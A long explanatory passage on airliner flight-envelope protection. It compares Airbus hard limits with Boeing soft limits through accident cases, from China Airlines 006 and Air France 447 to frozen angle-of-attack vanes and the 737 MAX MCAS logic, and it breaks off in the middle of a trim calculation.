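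Rogers also described a simulated upset in a Boeing 727 in which the recovery peaked at 3.5 to 4 g. The aircraft lost more than 5,000 feet and levelled out less than 5,000 feet above the ground. At 2.5 g it would have descended considerably further and might have hit the ground.

Rogers was tempted by an even higher figure, 4.9 g, but acknowledged after speaking to Airbus' senior vice-president for engineering that no engineering analysis supported it. He based the figure on arithmetic. An airliner that has burned much of its fuel needs less lift for each g, so an A320 at 130,000 pounds could pull 4.9 g with the same total lift that it needs for 3.8 g at take-off weight. But lift is only one of the loads on the structure, and a pilot can't assume that every part can withstand proportionally more g as the tanks empty.

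### China Airlines Flight 006

China Airlines Flight 006, the 747SP dive of 19 February 1985, is the standard example of a crew that needed more than 2.5 g, but it is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests.

The National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP, N4522V, 300 Nautical Miles Northwest of San Francisco* (1986) describes how the outer right engine lost thrust at 41,000 feet. The autopilot held altitude while the speed fell. It did not operate the rudder, so it could counter the uneven thrust only with the roll controls. The captain then disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster. Evans wrote that the autopilot had reached its limits and disconnected by itself, but the captain and first officer told investigators that the captain had disconnected it. The aircraft kept rolling to the right, dropped its nose and fell into cloud.

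Inside the cloud, the captain did not know the aircraft's attitude. He pulled back as the speed passed the operating maximum, and it dropped to between 80 and 100 knots, below the stalling speed of about 155 knots. He lowered the nose, and the speed again passed the maximum. The aircraft came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet, where he could see the horizon, and he regained stable flight at 9,500 feet. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the engine and failure to monitor the flight instruments, and listed his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

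The Aviation Safety Network lists load peaks of 4.8 g at 30,552 feet and 5.1 g at 19,083 feet, both well above the cloud base where the captain regained control. He was pulling hard without knowing which way up the aircraft was, and pulling in a steep bank can tighten a spiral instead of ending the dive. Seeing the horizon finally allowed him to recover.

The high loads may still have helped by keeping the speed from rising further, so a 2.5 g limit could have made the outcome worse. The limit could also have prevented the damage to the tail. The flight shows that a 747SP could survive 5 g, but not that the crew needed it.

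Lauber's point that an Airbus would have avoided the upset also applies partly to the 777. When the thrust of its two engines differs by more than about 10% of their rated thrust, the computers apply rudder to counter the yaw. In this way, newer Airbus and Boeing aircraft both reduce the need for an extreme recovery, whichever type of limit they have.

### Finding the limit by feel

Recoveries above 2.5 g are rare, and Evans wrote that a typical airline pilot may rarely exceed 1.25 g in a whole career. Rogers himself noted that airliners usually have no g meter, and that fear of overstressing the aircraft can delay a recovery or make it too gentle. A soft limit leaves the aircraft's full performance available, but the pilot has to judge how hard to pull to use it.

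The 1995 crash of American Airlines Flight 965, a Boeing 757, near Cali, Colombia, shows how difficult it can be to fly at the limit by hand. The crew tried to climb away from a mountain after a ground proximity warning. Rogers quoted the investigators' finding that, had the crew perfectly held the angle of attack at which the stick shaker activates, the aircraft could have been climbing 300 feet above the point of impact. The 757 had no fly-by-wire protection, so the pilots had to find that angle themselves while their speed, thrust and control forces kept changing. Rogers favoured letting pilots override such protection, but he acknowledged that a fly-by-wire design might have made a difference.

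The task is easier in the 777 than in the 757 because, at low speed or with the flaps extended, a mark on the pilot's display shows the pitch attitude at which the stick shaker will activate. Holding the aircraft on that mark still takes skill, whereas an A320 or A330 pilot only has to pull the stick to the stop.

### The pilots' union flight trials

Rogers' committee at the Air Line Pilots Association reported on flight trials comparing the two approaches. Evaluation pilots flew simulated terrain escapes in an Airbus A330-200 at Toulouse and a Boeing 777-300 in Seattle. In the standard escape manoeuvre for older jets, the pilot applies maximum thrust and raises the nose at about 3° per second until it is 15° to 20° up. The slow rate protects the aircraft from a stall or an overload, and the committee wanted to know whether fly-by-wire aircraft could do better.

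In the A330, pulling the stick fully back gave better and more consistent results than pulling up at 3° per second, with no added risk of leaving the flight envelope. Pilots needed no special training to do it. In the 777, an aggressive pull to 17.5° generally worked better than the slower pull. Cashman told Rogers that Boeing had always intended pilots to pull faster than 3° per second, although its written procedure didn't explicitly say so.

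The comparison between the two aircraft was less clear. In open-loop tests, where pilots make a set control input without correcting it, neither aircraft had a distinct advantage. In closed-loop tests, where pilots adjust their inputs to reach a target, pilots reached the target sooner and more consistently in the A330. The 777 could reach higher pitch rates and more g, which shortened the time it spent below its starting altitude but did not necessarily reduce the height it lost. These results support Airbus's claim that a full pull on its sidestick works better than a cautious manual pull-up, but they don't show that hard limits save more height than soft ones.

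The evaluation team still preferred soft limits. It called this a subjective judgement, based on the possibility of situations the designers had not foreseen. The trials did not test such situations, so the preference rests on the general argument for an override, not on the measurements. The committee's ideal was a combined system in which a full pull would give the maximum the software allows, and the pilot could then override that limit to get everything the wing can produce. It thought Boeing could move towards this by programming the 777 to treat an abrupt pull as a request for maximum performance.

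The trials also involved only one aircraft of each make, so they can't separate the effects of software from those of size, wing and engines. The pilots knew what manoeuvre they were about to fly, whereas a startled airline crew might pull later or less firmly. The pilots' union had an interest in preserving pilots' authority, though that makes its findings in favour of the A330 more credible.

Habit was another obstacle to using the hard limit. Before the report, none of the US airlines flying fly-by-wire Airbus aircraft followed the manufacturer's full-back-stick procedure, because none thought it prudent. Their own procedure was to pull gently, even though the system let crews pull without hesitation.

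Flight into terrain, the problem the trials addressed, has also become less dominant. The most advanced terrain warning systems of 1999 already gave up to 60 seconds' notice, much more time than a last-second pull-up allows. African Pilot (2026) reports that between 2019 and 2024, loss of control overtook flight into terrain as the main cause of deaths in commercial aviation. A protection's ability to prevent a stall or an upset now matters more than a small difference in an escape climb.

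SE040, the US recommendation that accepts "hard or soft limits", calls for new designs to protect against low speed, high angle of attack and excessive bank, and to compensate for uneven thrust. According to SKYbrary, Airbus, Boeing, Embraer and Bombardier agreed to build envelope protection into future aircraft. The recommendation does not mention load factor, so it does not settle the dispute over 2.5 g.

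### Malaysia Airlines Flight 124

On 1 August 2005, a Malaysia Airlines 777-200 was climbing out of Perth for Kuala Lumpur when false acceleration data made it pitch up. The cause was a software error in its air data inertial reference unit (ADIRU).

The 777 has one air data inertial reference unit (ADIRU), with spare parts inside it, and a separate backup unit, whereas the A330 has three ADIRUs. The 777's ADIRU contained six accelerometers. In June 2001 the fifth had failed and produced a high value, although most failed accelerometers read zero. The ADIRU recorded the failure and stopped using the accelerometer, but after a restart the software did not check that record. When the sixth accelerometer failed four years later, the software correctly excluded it but brought the fifth back into the calculations for the flight controls.

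The error had been present in every version of the software, but other functions suppressed its effect until a revision in December 1998 exposed it again. Certification tests never reproduced the sequence needed to trigger it, in which an accelerometer failed with a high reading, the unit restarted and a second accelerometer failed. The spare accelerometers also allowed airlines to postpone repairs. The maintenance computer had recorded the first failure, but the rules did not require the airline to replace the unit, a decision Boeing described as economic.

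The false data was marked as valid. Within a fraction of a second, the recorded vertical acceleration went from about 1 g to −2.3 g. The 777's control law uses load factor, so a sudden negative reading would cause it to command nose-up elevator. The table is based on the ATSB's reconstruction from the flight recorder.

| Time after the fault | Altitude and airspeed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
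| 0 seconds | 36,571 feet, 271 knots | False accelerations began with the autopilot and autothrottle on |
| By 18 seconds | 38,590 feet, 241 knots | The nose reached 17.6° up, the autopilot disengaged, and the thrust levers moved back |
| By 43 seconds | 41,480 feet, 171 knots | The aircraft reached the top of its climb and the stick shaker activated |
| 49 to 53 seconds | About 41,300 feet, 158.5 knots | Airspeed reached its minimum and the aircraft began to descend |
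| 88 seconds | Descending | The crew re-engaged the autopilot for five seconds |
| 146 to 156 seconds | 38,000 to 38,600 feet | The first officer engaged the autopilot again and the nose rose to 12.7° |

The aircraft had lost about 112 knots in less than a minute. As it pitched up, the crew saw a low-airspeed message and a display that showed the speed approaching the stall and overspeed limits at the same time. The autopilot's stall and overspeed protections also became active together. The airspeed, altitude and attitude readings were correct, but the false acceleration had probably corrupted the calculated limits shown beside the airspeed. By the top of the climb, though, the aircraft was in fact slow, so the stick shaker's warning was probably genuine, and a crew that ignored every stall warning could have made matters worse.

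Boeing's other aircraft types had a checklist for unreliable airspeed, which listed simultaneous stall and overspeed warnings as a sign. The 777 did not have this checklist because its designers expected the redundant system to prevent such contradictions. The crew asked air traffic control to confirm their altitude and groundspeed.

The pilots could override much of what the aircraft was doing. The captain disconnected the autopilot, pushed the nose down and pulled the thrust levers back. He later reported no further control difficulties in manual flight. The primary flight computers also reduced the pitch-up by comparing the ADIRU's accelerations with those from the backup unit and using a middle value. Boeing had included this function to guard against faulty ADIRU data, and kept it even after concluding from analysis and testing that such data could not occur.

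The autothrottle was harder to stop. The captain pressed the disconnect switches on the thrust levers and the engage button on the panel, but the separate arming switches stayed on. An armed autothrottle can re-engage by itself, and this one did, pushing the levers forward in response to an apparent low speed. More thrust also tends to raise the nose, because the engines hang below the wing. At about 3,000 feet on the approach to Perth, the display again indicated low airspeed, and the autothrottle again added thrust.

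The crew re-engaged the autopilot five times and disconnected it within about 15 seconds each time, after it lost its pitch mode or moved the aircraft in a way they did not want. They landed by hand 35 minutes after the fault began.

The ATSB's sequence of events does not record the crew using the switch that disconnects the primary flight computers. Disconnecting them would have removed the false accelerations from the manual control path, but the switch was not designed to disarm the autothrottle. It would also have removed the comparison with the backup unit and every protection while the crew were struggling with an aircraft close to a stall.

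Soft limits therefore gave this crew only part of their control. The pilots could push against the column, but the false data also acted through the autopilot and autothrottle, each with its own controls. To keep their authority over the 777, the pilots had to know which of these systems was still active, and they had no single control that would shut off all of them.

On 29 August 2005, the FAA ordered airlines to return to the software version that had suppressed the error, and a corrected version followed in November. In late 2006 Boeing gave 777 crews an unreliable-airspeed checklist and new training material on disconnecting the primary flight computers. It also rewrote the operations manual to explain more clearly how disconnecting the autothrottle differs from disarming it.

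## Iced and frozen sensors on Airbus aircraft, 2008 to 2014

The faults on the Malaysia Airlines flight and on Qantas Flight 72, the A330 that pitched down twice in 2008 on false angle-of-attack data, each began inside a single unit. Voting among three sensors guards against such faults, but ice can affect several sensors at once because identical probes on the same nose fly through the same cloud. Between 2008 and 2014, ice disabled the stall protection on one Airbus without any warning to the crew, caused the computers on another to turn it off, and made a third pitch down as if it were stalling.

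### XL Airways Germany Flight 888T

On 27 November 2008, an A320 took off from Perpignan in southern France for a series of in-flight checks. XL Airways Germany was about to return the aircraft to its owner, Air New Zealand, and the lease required the checks. Two XL Airways pilots were flying, and an Air New Zealand pilot sat behind them to follow the checks. Four other people were on board.

Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the newly painted fuselage. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the maintenance manual calls for tape over the gaps around each angle-of-attack sensor before a wash, but the workers had probably not masked them properly. Water entered the bodies of sensors 1 and 2. Heaters warm the sensors' outside vanes but not the inside of their bodies.

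According to the French accident investigation bureau (BEA) findings reproduced in *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* (Albright, 2016), water in the angle-of-attack sensors froze at 32,000 feet, and both vanes stopped within about two minutes of each other, at 4.2° and 3.8°. Both angles were normal for cruise, and the sensor monitoring raised no alarm because the two values agreed.

The crew had one clue, a message on a small display to check the gross weight, but they did not notice it. The A320 estimates its own weight in two ways, from the angle of attack and from the take-off weight minus the fuel burned, and the message appeared because the two estimates had diverged. With the measured angle of attack frozen, calculated lift falls with the square of airspeed, so an aircraft that slows from 250 to 200 knots appears to lose 36% of its weight.

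One planned check was to slow the aircraft until the angle-of-attack protection activated. Airbus test crews do this at about 14,000 feet. According to BEA's *Information Sheet I*, the crew had to shorten the flight because they could not carry out the programme in general airspace. They improvised and began the low-speed check at about 4,000 feet while descending towards the airport. The captain levelled off at 3,000 feet with the engines at idle and let the speed fall.

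The aircraft slowed through 107 knots, the lowest speed the protection should have allowed. Sensor 3, which was still working, triggered the stall warning seven seconds later, at 99 knots and with the nose 18.6° up.

The limit speeds on the captain's display were also wrong. In steady flight, the lift equation gives the speed at which the aircraft reaches alpha prot, the angle where the protection begins, as

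V(prot) = V × √[C(α) / C(α prot)]

where V is the current speed and C the lift coefficient at each angle. If the measured angle α is frozen, the square root is constant for a given flap setting. The displayed limit then falls in step with the airspeed, and the aircraft never reaches it however slowly it flies. The BEA found this proportional error in the recorded data. Only an independent figure could have exposed it, such as the minimum speeds printed in the check programme, but the crew had not read those out.

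The frozen vanes also kept the automatic trim from stopping. It normally stops at alpha prot, but the computers never detected that angle and kept trimming as the aircraft slowed. In 35 seconds the stabilizer moved nose-up from 4.4° to its stop at 11.2°. The captain responded to the stall warning with full thrust and forward stick, the standard technique. But the thrust also raised the nose, and the stabilizer was already overpowering the elevator.

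Ten seconds after the warning, the flight controls dropped to direct law because the aircraft's violent rolling and pitching had made the measured airspeeds diverge. Automatic trim then stopped working altogether. A message to trim by hand appeared, but none of the crew touched the trim wheel. The aircraft briefly regained 138 knots with its wings nearly level. The nose then rose to 57° even though the stick was fully forward, and the speed fell below 40 knots. The aircraft hit the sea 62 seconds after the first stall warning, killing all seven people on board.

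The BEA attributed the accident to the improvised demonstration as well as to the blocked sensors. *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008*, a SKYbrary summary of the BEA's report, lists the low height and the use of a programme written for test crews among the contributing factors. A trained test crew would have planned for the protection to fail and set a speed at which to abandon the check, but these pilots relied on the protection to work.

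### Air France Flight 447

Six months later, on 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic with 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two co-pilots were at the controls.

An airliner measures its speed with pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. The A330 has three, all heated. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) explains that ice crystals at high altitude can bounce off the outside of a probe but collect inside the tube faster than the heater can melt them. The measured pressure then drops, and so does the indicated speed. The blockage usually clears within a minute or two.

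The A330's flight control computers normally use the median of the three measured airspeeds. If they reject one, they average the other two, and if those also disagree by too much, they reject both and switch to alternate law. A separate check triggers alternate law if the chosen speed drops by more than 30 knots in a second, which can detect when two probes ice over at the same time and lower the median.

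| Time after autopilot disconnection | Altitude | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 35,000 feet | The autopilot disconnected, followed by the autothrust. The speed on the left display fell from about 275 to 60 knots, and the control law changed to alternate |
| 31 seconds | About 37,000 feet, climbing | The left display showed a valid speed again, 223 knots |
| 46 seconds | Still climbing | A continuous stall warning began. The pilot flying applied full thrust and kept pulling back |
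| About 1 minute | Approaching 38,000 feet, the highest point | All three displayed speeds agreed, at 185 knots |
| 1 minute 40 seconds | About 35,000 feet, falling | The stall warning stopped, with the angle of attack above 40° |
| About 2 minutes 12 seconds | Falling | The pilot flying began to push forward, and the warning started again |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | Sea level | Impact |

In the first seconds the pilot flying had raised the nose to 11°, and the aircraft climbed, losing speed. The other co-pilot announced the change to alternate law and asked several times for a descent. The pilot flying pushed forward briefly, which reduced the climb but didn't end it. After the continuous warning began, the pilot flying resumed nose-up commands. As at Perpignan, automatic trim followed them, and in about a minute the stabilizer moved from 3° to 13° nose-up, where it stayed.

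The stall warning became misleading once the aircraft was deep in the stall. It sounds when the highest valid angle of attack exceeds a threshold, but below about 60 knots of measured airspeed the computers treat all angle-of-attack values as invalid, because a vane needs enough airflow to line up properly. In the stall, air struck the probes at a steep angle, so the measured speeds fell so low that the warning stopped after 54 seconds. When the pilot flying later lowered the nose, the angle of attack decreased, the speeds became valid and the warning returned. A pilot guided by the sound could have concluded that pushing forward, which was the correct action, was causing the stall. Flying's *The Final Chapter* reports that the BEA recommended a review of how stall warnings work at very low airspeeds.

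The displays did not show the crew the angle of attack, and the nose was above the horizon. At the last recorded moment, the aircraft was descending at 10,912 feet per minute (about 108 knots) with a groundspeed of 107 knots, so its path was about 45° below horizontal. The nose was 16° up, so the angle of attack was roughly 60°, ignoring any wind.

All three speed displays agreed again within about a minute, but the A330's flight control computers do not reuse a source they have rejected, so the aircraft stayed in alternate law for the rest of the flight. Normal law has an angle-of-attack limit, lost in alternate law, that would probably have kept those nose-up commands from stalling the wing.

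Airbus designed the system to withdraw the limit because the angle at which the protection activates depends on Mach number, which the computers calculate from the same pitot probes. With false speeds, the protection might have pushed the nose down when nothing was wrong. The design instead returned control to the pilots when the data became uncertain, which is safe only if they can fly the aircraft by hand at 35,000 feet, where the margin between cruise and stall is narrow. The co-pilot who was flying had 807 hours on type. His listed simulator training in alternate law dated from his A320 course in 2004, and his later A330 and A340 courses covered only the differences between the types.

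According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, Airbus and Air France had already recognised deficiencies in the probes, and modifications began two days before the accident. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had studied earlier icing events and decided not to require the probes to be replaced.

### The sensor plates of 2012

In the incidents described so far, ice had removed protection from aircraft that needed it. In 2012, ice jammed all of the angle-of-attack probes on an A330 during a climb. When the Mach number increased, the autopilot disconnected and the protection engaged unnecessarily.

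The suspected cause was the conic plate, a type of mounting plate that surrounds the vane where it meets the fuselage. AIN's *EASA Issues Emergency AD on A330/340* (2012), a trade press notice, reported that EASA had ordered operators of the A330 and A340 to change their manuals to guard against blocked probes. A US directive of 17 December, reposted in *US FAA and EASA issue Emergency Airworthiness Directive on Airbus A320 family* (2012), addressed the same concern on the smaller A320 family. The lasting remedy was to replace the conic plates with flat ones, which made the special procedure unnecessary, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2014).

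The danger was not limited to one plate design. EASA's *AD 2014-0103* (2014) warned in general terms that if two or three probes block at the same angle, the protection may activate and the crew may be unable to counter it with the sidestick. Later that year, another crew experienced most of this sequence.

### The Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao

On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa A321 left Bilbao for Munich in the rain with 109 people on board. According to an interim report by Germany's accident investigation bureau (BFU, 2015), the vanes of angle-of-attack sensors 1 and 2 froze about eight minutes after take-off, near 19,500 feet and at −35°C. The recorder showed constant values of 4.2° and 4.6°, and the manufacturer's analysis put the value in use at about 4.5°. Sensor 3 kept working.

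Nothing happened at first, because the aircraft was still climbing at about that angle and the protection threshold, alpha prot, was higher. But alpha prot decreases as Mach number rises, so it fell towards the frozen value as the aircraft climbed and accelerated. The commander saw the band that marks the protection speed rise unusually fast on the airspeed display. The co-pilot, who was flying, reduced the rate of climb to let the aircraft speed up. This is the natural response to a shrinking speed margin, but with the vanes frozen, the higher Mach number brought the threshold even closer to the frozen value.

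The co-pilot then disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose by hand. With the autopilot off, the protection takes over when the measured angle of attack reaches alpha prot, rather than when it exceeds alpha prot by 1°. At Mach 0.675, alpha prot was 4.2° and the frozen value was 0.3° above it. Disconnecting the autopilot, the first step most pilots would take to regain control, therefore activated the protection immediately.

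The nose dropped from 4.5° above the horizon to 3.5° below it. Over 15 seconds the co-pilot pulled the stick three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft kept descending, at up to 4,000 feet per minute. About 45 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the co-pilot said that the aircraft was barely responding, and the commander took over and pulled the stick fully back. The nose rose, and less than a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft levelled off at 27,000 feet, about 4,000 feet below where the trouble had begun.

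Full back stick therefore stopped this descent, but to stay level the crew had to hold the stick more than halfway back for the next 54 minutes. They could not use trim to relieve the force, because the protection stores the trim position when it activates and allows no further nose-up trim.

### How two frozen vanes outvote a good one

The A321's elevator aileron computers (ELACs) compare each sensor's angle of attack reading with the mean of all three and reject a sensor whose reading is too far from that mean. If sensors 1 and 2 are frozen at 4.5° and sensor 3 correctly reads 1.5°, the mean is 3.5°, and the correct reading is the furthest from it.

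The mean is (4.5 + 4.5 + 1.5) / 3 = 3.5°. Each frozen value is 1° from the mean, and the correct value is 2° from it. With a threshold of, say, 1.5°, the computers keep both frozen sensors and reject the correct one.

If two sensors agree on a false value and the third, correct sensor differs from them by d, the mean lies d/3 from the false values and 2d/3 from the correct one. The correct sensor is always twice as far from the mean, so it always crosses the threshold first. A median vote would also select the false value, because the median of 4.5, 4.5 and 1.5 is 4.5. On the Lufthansa flight, the ELACs rejected the third air data unit, whose vane was working, 62 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

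By then the vote had little effect on the protection, because the ELACs use only the first two sources for their further calculations as long as both remain valid. The third serves as a check. This is also why a working sensor could trigger the stall warning at Perpignan but not the protection.

Freezing is an especially awkward fault for a voting system because the faulty sensors can still agree. Two electronic faults would probably produce different wrong values, but two vanes that freeze a minute apart in steady flight both stop near the true angle, so their readings match. The error appears later, when the true angle changes and only the third vane follows it. At Perpignan, the true angle rose and the frozen vanes concealed a stall. Over Spain, it fell as the aircraft accelerated, and similar frozen readings of about 4° falsely indicated a stall.

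A shared cause can greatly increase the calculated risk of vanes freezing together. Suppose, for illustration, that each vane has a chance of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour of freezing. If the three are independent, the chance that some pair freezes in the same hour is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, below the one-in-a-billion limit for catastrophic failures. Now suppose that in one case in a hundred, whatever froze the first vane also freezes another. The chance that a pair freezes rises to about 3 × 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher and too high even for a failure classed as hazardous. Almost all of the risk then comes from the shared cause, and using a more reliable vane or adding another identical one may do little to reduce it. At the time of its report, the BFU was collecting airline data on how often sensors had stuck at a constant value, to estimate the true probability.

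### Why pulling back may not be enough

When the protection is active, the stick commands an angle of attack, from alpha prot when released to alpha max when fully back. If the measured angle exceeds the commanded angle, the computers lower the nose. Normally the measured angle then falls, and the nose-down command ends. A frozen vane does not register the change, so the command continues even though the real angle of attack is already low.

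To stop the nose-down command, the pilot must command an angle at least as high as the frozen reading. How far back the stick must go depends on the two thresholds, which both fall as Mach number rises. The calculation below uses a frozen value of 4.5°. Only the thresholds in the first row come from the Lufthansa flight. The others are illustrative, based on a constant 1.6° gap between the thresholds and a stick command that increases evenly with stick movement.

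| Condition | Alpha prot | Alpha max | Stick travel needed to command 4.5° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.675 | 4.2° | 5.8° | 19% |
| Higher Mach number | 3.4° | 5.0° | 69% |
| Higher still | 2.8° | 4.4° | More than 100% |

In the last row, even full back stick commands only 4.4°. The computers still calculate that the angle is too high and keep pushing the nose down. The dive also raises the Mach number, which lowers the thresholds further and makes the fault worse. AIN's *EASA Issues AD for A320/330/340 Flight Manuals* (2014) quotes EASA's warning that in the worst case the nose-down movement "cannot be stopped with backward sidestick inputs, even in the full aft position". According to a directive quoted in *OEB Alpha Prot*, a pilots' forum thread, this can happen even when the aircraft is flying faster than its minimum selectable speed.

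The Lufthansa crew may have been fairly close to that point. They levelled off at Mach 0.79 with the stick about two-thirds back, conditions similar to those in the middle row. On the same assumptions, alpha max was then only about half a degree above the frozen value.

In 1999, Rogers had argued against hard limits by citing vanes welded by lightning, which would have created almost the same situation. A Boeing 777's soft limit would not have limited how much the pilot could command, whereas the full travel of the Airbus stick might not have been enough.

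### Switching off the air data

After levelling off, the Lufthansa crew looked for the cause. They confirmed the airspeed by comparing it with tables of pitch and power. Their handbook had no procedure that matched the symptoms, and resetting the two flight augmentation computers one after the other had no effect. The aircraft had automatically sent its angle-of-attack values to the airline's technicians, and the crew began exchanging text messages with the technicians.

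The technicians first suggested switching off air data unit 3, if necessary. The crew did so, but nothing changed because the ELACs had already rejected that unit, which had the good sensor. The crew switched it back on. Sixteen minutes later the technicians wrote that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen, and that switching off both of their units would put the aircraft into alternate law. They added that switching off unit 2 alone might be enough.

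The ELACs had already discarded unit 3, so losing unit 2 left them with only one source. The control law changed to alternate, which removed the protection, and the crew could release the stick. Automatic trim and the autopilot also worked again. The aircraft landed safely 50 minutes later.

This solution removed the protection without correcting the measurement. The computers could not identify the good vane, and the pilots had no control for telling the computers which one to trust. The pilots could only leave the system with too few sources to run the protection. This was a sound choice for a crew in level flight with plenty of speed, but it left them without the angle-of-attack limit, and a vane stuck at 4.5° cannot warn of a real stall either.

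The crew also had enough time to diagnose the problem, which took almost an hour and needed help from the ground. Other crews might not have that long. An aircraft descending from 31,000 feet at a steady 4,000 feet per minute would reach the sea in less than eight minutes.

Airbus turned the improvised remedy into a procedure. On 8 December 2014, it told A320-family operators that crews should switch off two of the three air data units if the protection activated wrongly. EASA made the procedure mandatory the next day and required operators to inform crews before their next flight. EASA's *Airplane Flight Manual* (2014), a matching emergency directive, covered the A330 and A340. Crews no longer need to know which vanes have frozen, because switching off any two units disables the protection.

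The manufacturer examined the three sensors with the BFU present and found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain the blockage. EASA's *Navigation* (2015), a directive for the A320 family, nevertheless required the replacement of angle-of-attack sensors. It superseded the emergency directive of the previous December, which had dealt with procedures.

### Estimating air data by other means

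Better probes are less likely to fail together. Another defence is to compare their readings with those from a source that works on a different principle, as Airbus does on the A350. BEA's *Incident survenu à l’AIRBUS A350-900 immatriculé F-HTYO exploité par Air France* (2025), a report on a 2023 incident, describes the system.

The A350's flight control computers monitor five sources of air data: three main units, a standby instrument and a backup estimate that uses no pitot probe. At low Mach numbers the backup estimate comes from the angle of attack and the aircraft's weight. Rearranging the lift equation for level flight gives

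V = √[2W / (ρSC)]

where W is the weight and C the lift coefficient at the measured angle of attack. At high Mach numbers, the estimate comes instead from pressure sensors in the engines. Ice in the pitot probes would not directly affect either method, though a frozen angle-of-attack vane would corrupt the first. An additional angle-of-attack probe helps the computers monitor the others. The A320 at Perpignan had used the same relationship between angle, speed and weight, but only to produce a message about its weight.

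The A350 also loses protection less readily. With at least three valid sources, it stays in normal law. With two, it changes to alternate law but keeps the autopilot, autothrust and its protections, though the protections may be weaker. It loses all of these and enters direct law only when the backup estimate is the last source left. Unlike the A330, it can reuse a rejected source that becomes valid again, so a blockage lasting half a minute need not remove full protection for the rest of the flight.

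The 2023 incident tested this design with a different kind of shared failure. Air France Flight 291 was returning to Osaka because of weather radar faults when its radome, the nose cover over the radar, collapsed at about 30,000 feet. A collision with a falcon had very probably damaged it earlier. The deformed nose disturbed the air reaching several probes at once, and the control law switched between normal and alternate several times over the next two hours. When the crew extended the flaps, the displayed speeds dropped suddenly and differed from one another. The crew selected the backup speed on one side, disconnected the autopilot and autothrust, and landed by hand with all 323 people on board unhurt.

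The extra sources also gave the crew more to understand. The backup speed they had selected was reliable only while the engines' fan speed stayed at or above 40%, so one pilot had to keep watching it. The selector changes only what the pilots see, so they can be looking at a good speed while the autopilot or the control laws use a bad one. The operating manual wrongly stated that the control laws would not reuse a rejected source, and its table of control-law changes omitted the combination of failures that occurred on this flight. Airbus has since revised the A350's operating and training manuals.

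## MCAS and the two 737 MAX accidents

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, could move the whole stabilizer on data from one angle-of-attack vane. The A350's computers, by contrast, compare five sources of air data. False readings triggered MCAS on two flights less than five months apart. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

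### Why the aircraft needed MCAS

The MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner that dates from 1967, and Boeing fitted it with larger, more efficient engines. A 737 sits low on its landing gear, so Boeing had to mount these engines further forward and higher than on earlier 737s. At a high angle of attack, the engine casings produce some lift. Because they are ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity, this lift pushes the nose up, and a pilot pulling towards a stall would feel the control column get lighter.

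Certification rules limit how light the control column may get as the aircraft approaches a stall, so that the pilot has to keep pulling and is less likely to pull too far. MCAS restored the column force by trimming the stabilizer nose-down as the angle of attack rose. KNKT's *2018 035 PK LQP Final Report*, the Indonesian safety committee's report on the first accident, states that MCAS was meant to improve the way column force increased and to reduce the tendency to pitch up.

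Boeing certified MCAS as a handling aid within the Speed Trim System, which already moved the stabilizer automatically in manual flight. The 737's pilots, like those of other Boeing aircraft, expected to have final authority over the airplane. The 777's soft limit also makes the column heavier near a stall, but MCAS did this by moving the stabilizer, which can overpower the elevator. Each nose-down command increased the force the pilot felt and reduced the pilot's ability to raise the nose by pulling back.

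### How the function grew

MCAS began as a small function for high speeds. It activated when the angle of attack and load factor were both high, which an airline crew would encounter only in a maneuver like a very tight turn. It could move the stabilizer by up to 0.6°.

In 2016, after flight tests showed that column forces also became light at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to cover those speeds. Boeing removed the load-factor trigger and raised the limit on stabilizer movement to about 2.5°, because slower air produces less force on the tail for each degree of movement. The new limit was four times the old one and about 60% of the stabilizer's nose-down travel from its level position.

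Removing the second trigger was at least as important, because a false angle-of-attack reading in ordinary 1 g flight could set off the second version of MCAS but not the first. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that the chief project engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it. Boeing also rejected an MCAS indicator light.

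### The original logic

The MAX has two angle-of-attack vanes and two flight control computers, and each computer used only the vane on its own side. On each flight, one computer was the master and ran MCAS. The left computer took this role when the aircraft powered up, and the two then alternated from flight to flight. A faulty left vane could therefore trigger MCAS on one flight but not on the next.

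KNKT and the FAA (2020), in its summary of the aircraft's safety review, describe the following sequence:

1. With the flaps up and the autopilot off, the master computer compared its angle of attack with a threshold that depended on Mach number.
2. Above the threshold, it trimmed the stabilizer nose-down. The size of the command depended on the angle of attack and Mach number, but not on where the stabilizer already was.
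3. If a pilot pressed the electric trim switch on the control wheel, the command stopped and the stabilizer moved the way the pilot wanted.
4. When the pilot released the switch, MCAS reset itself, on the assumption that the pilot had fully restored the trim.
5. If the measured angle was still above the threshold five seconds later, MCAS issued a new command.

In a real approach to a stall, the angle of attack would soon fall, and MCAS would then return the stabilizer to its original position. A faulty vane, however, could keep indicating a high angle indefinitely. In that case, MCAS would issue only one command if the pilot never touched the trim switch. Using the switch stopped that command but allowed another, so if the pilot trimmed back only part of the way each time, the stabilizer was further nose-down after each cycle.

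### How repeated commands outrun the elevator

The 737's trim indicator counts in units of one degree, from 0 at the nose-down stop to about 17 at the nose-up end. The flight recorders imply that MCAS moved the stabilizer at about 0.27 units per second, while the pilots' switches moved it at only about 0.2 with the flaps up. If MCAS runs for *m* seconds and the pilot then trims for *p* seconds, the stabilizer changes by

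0.2*p* − 0.27*m*

A full command of 2.5 units takes just over nine seconds, and a pilot needs about 12.5 seconds on the switch to undo it.

Suppose an aircraft is in trim at 5.5 units, and the pilot responds to each full MCAS command with two seconds of nose-up trim. Suppose also, for illustration, that full elevator can balance a stabilizer up to 4 units out of trim.

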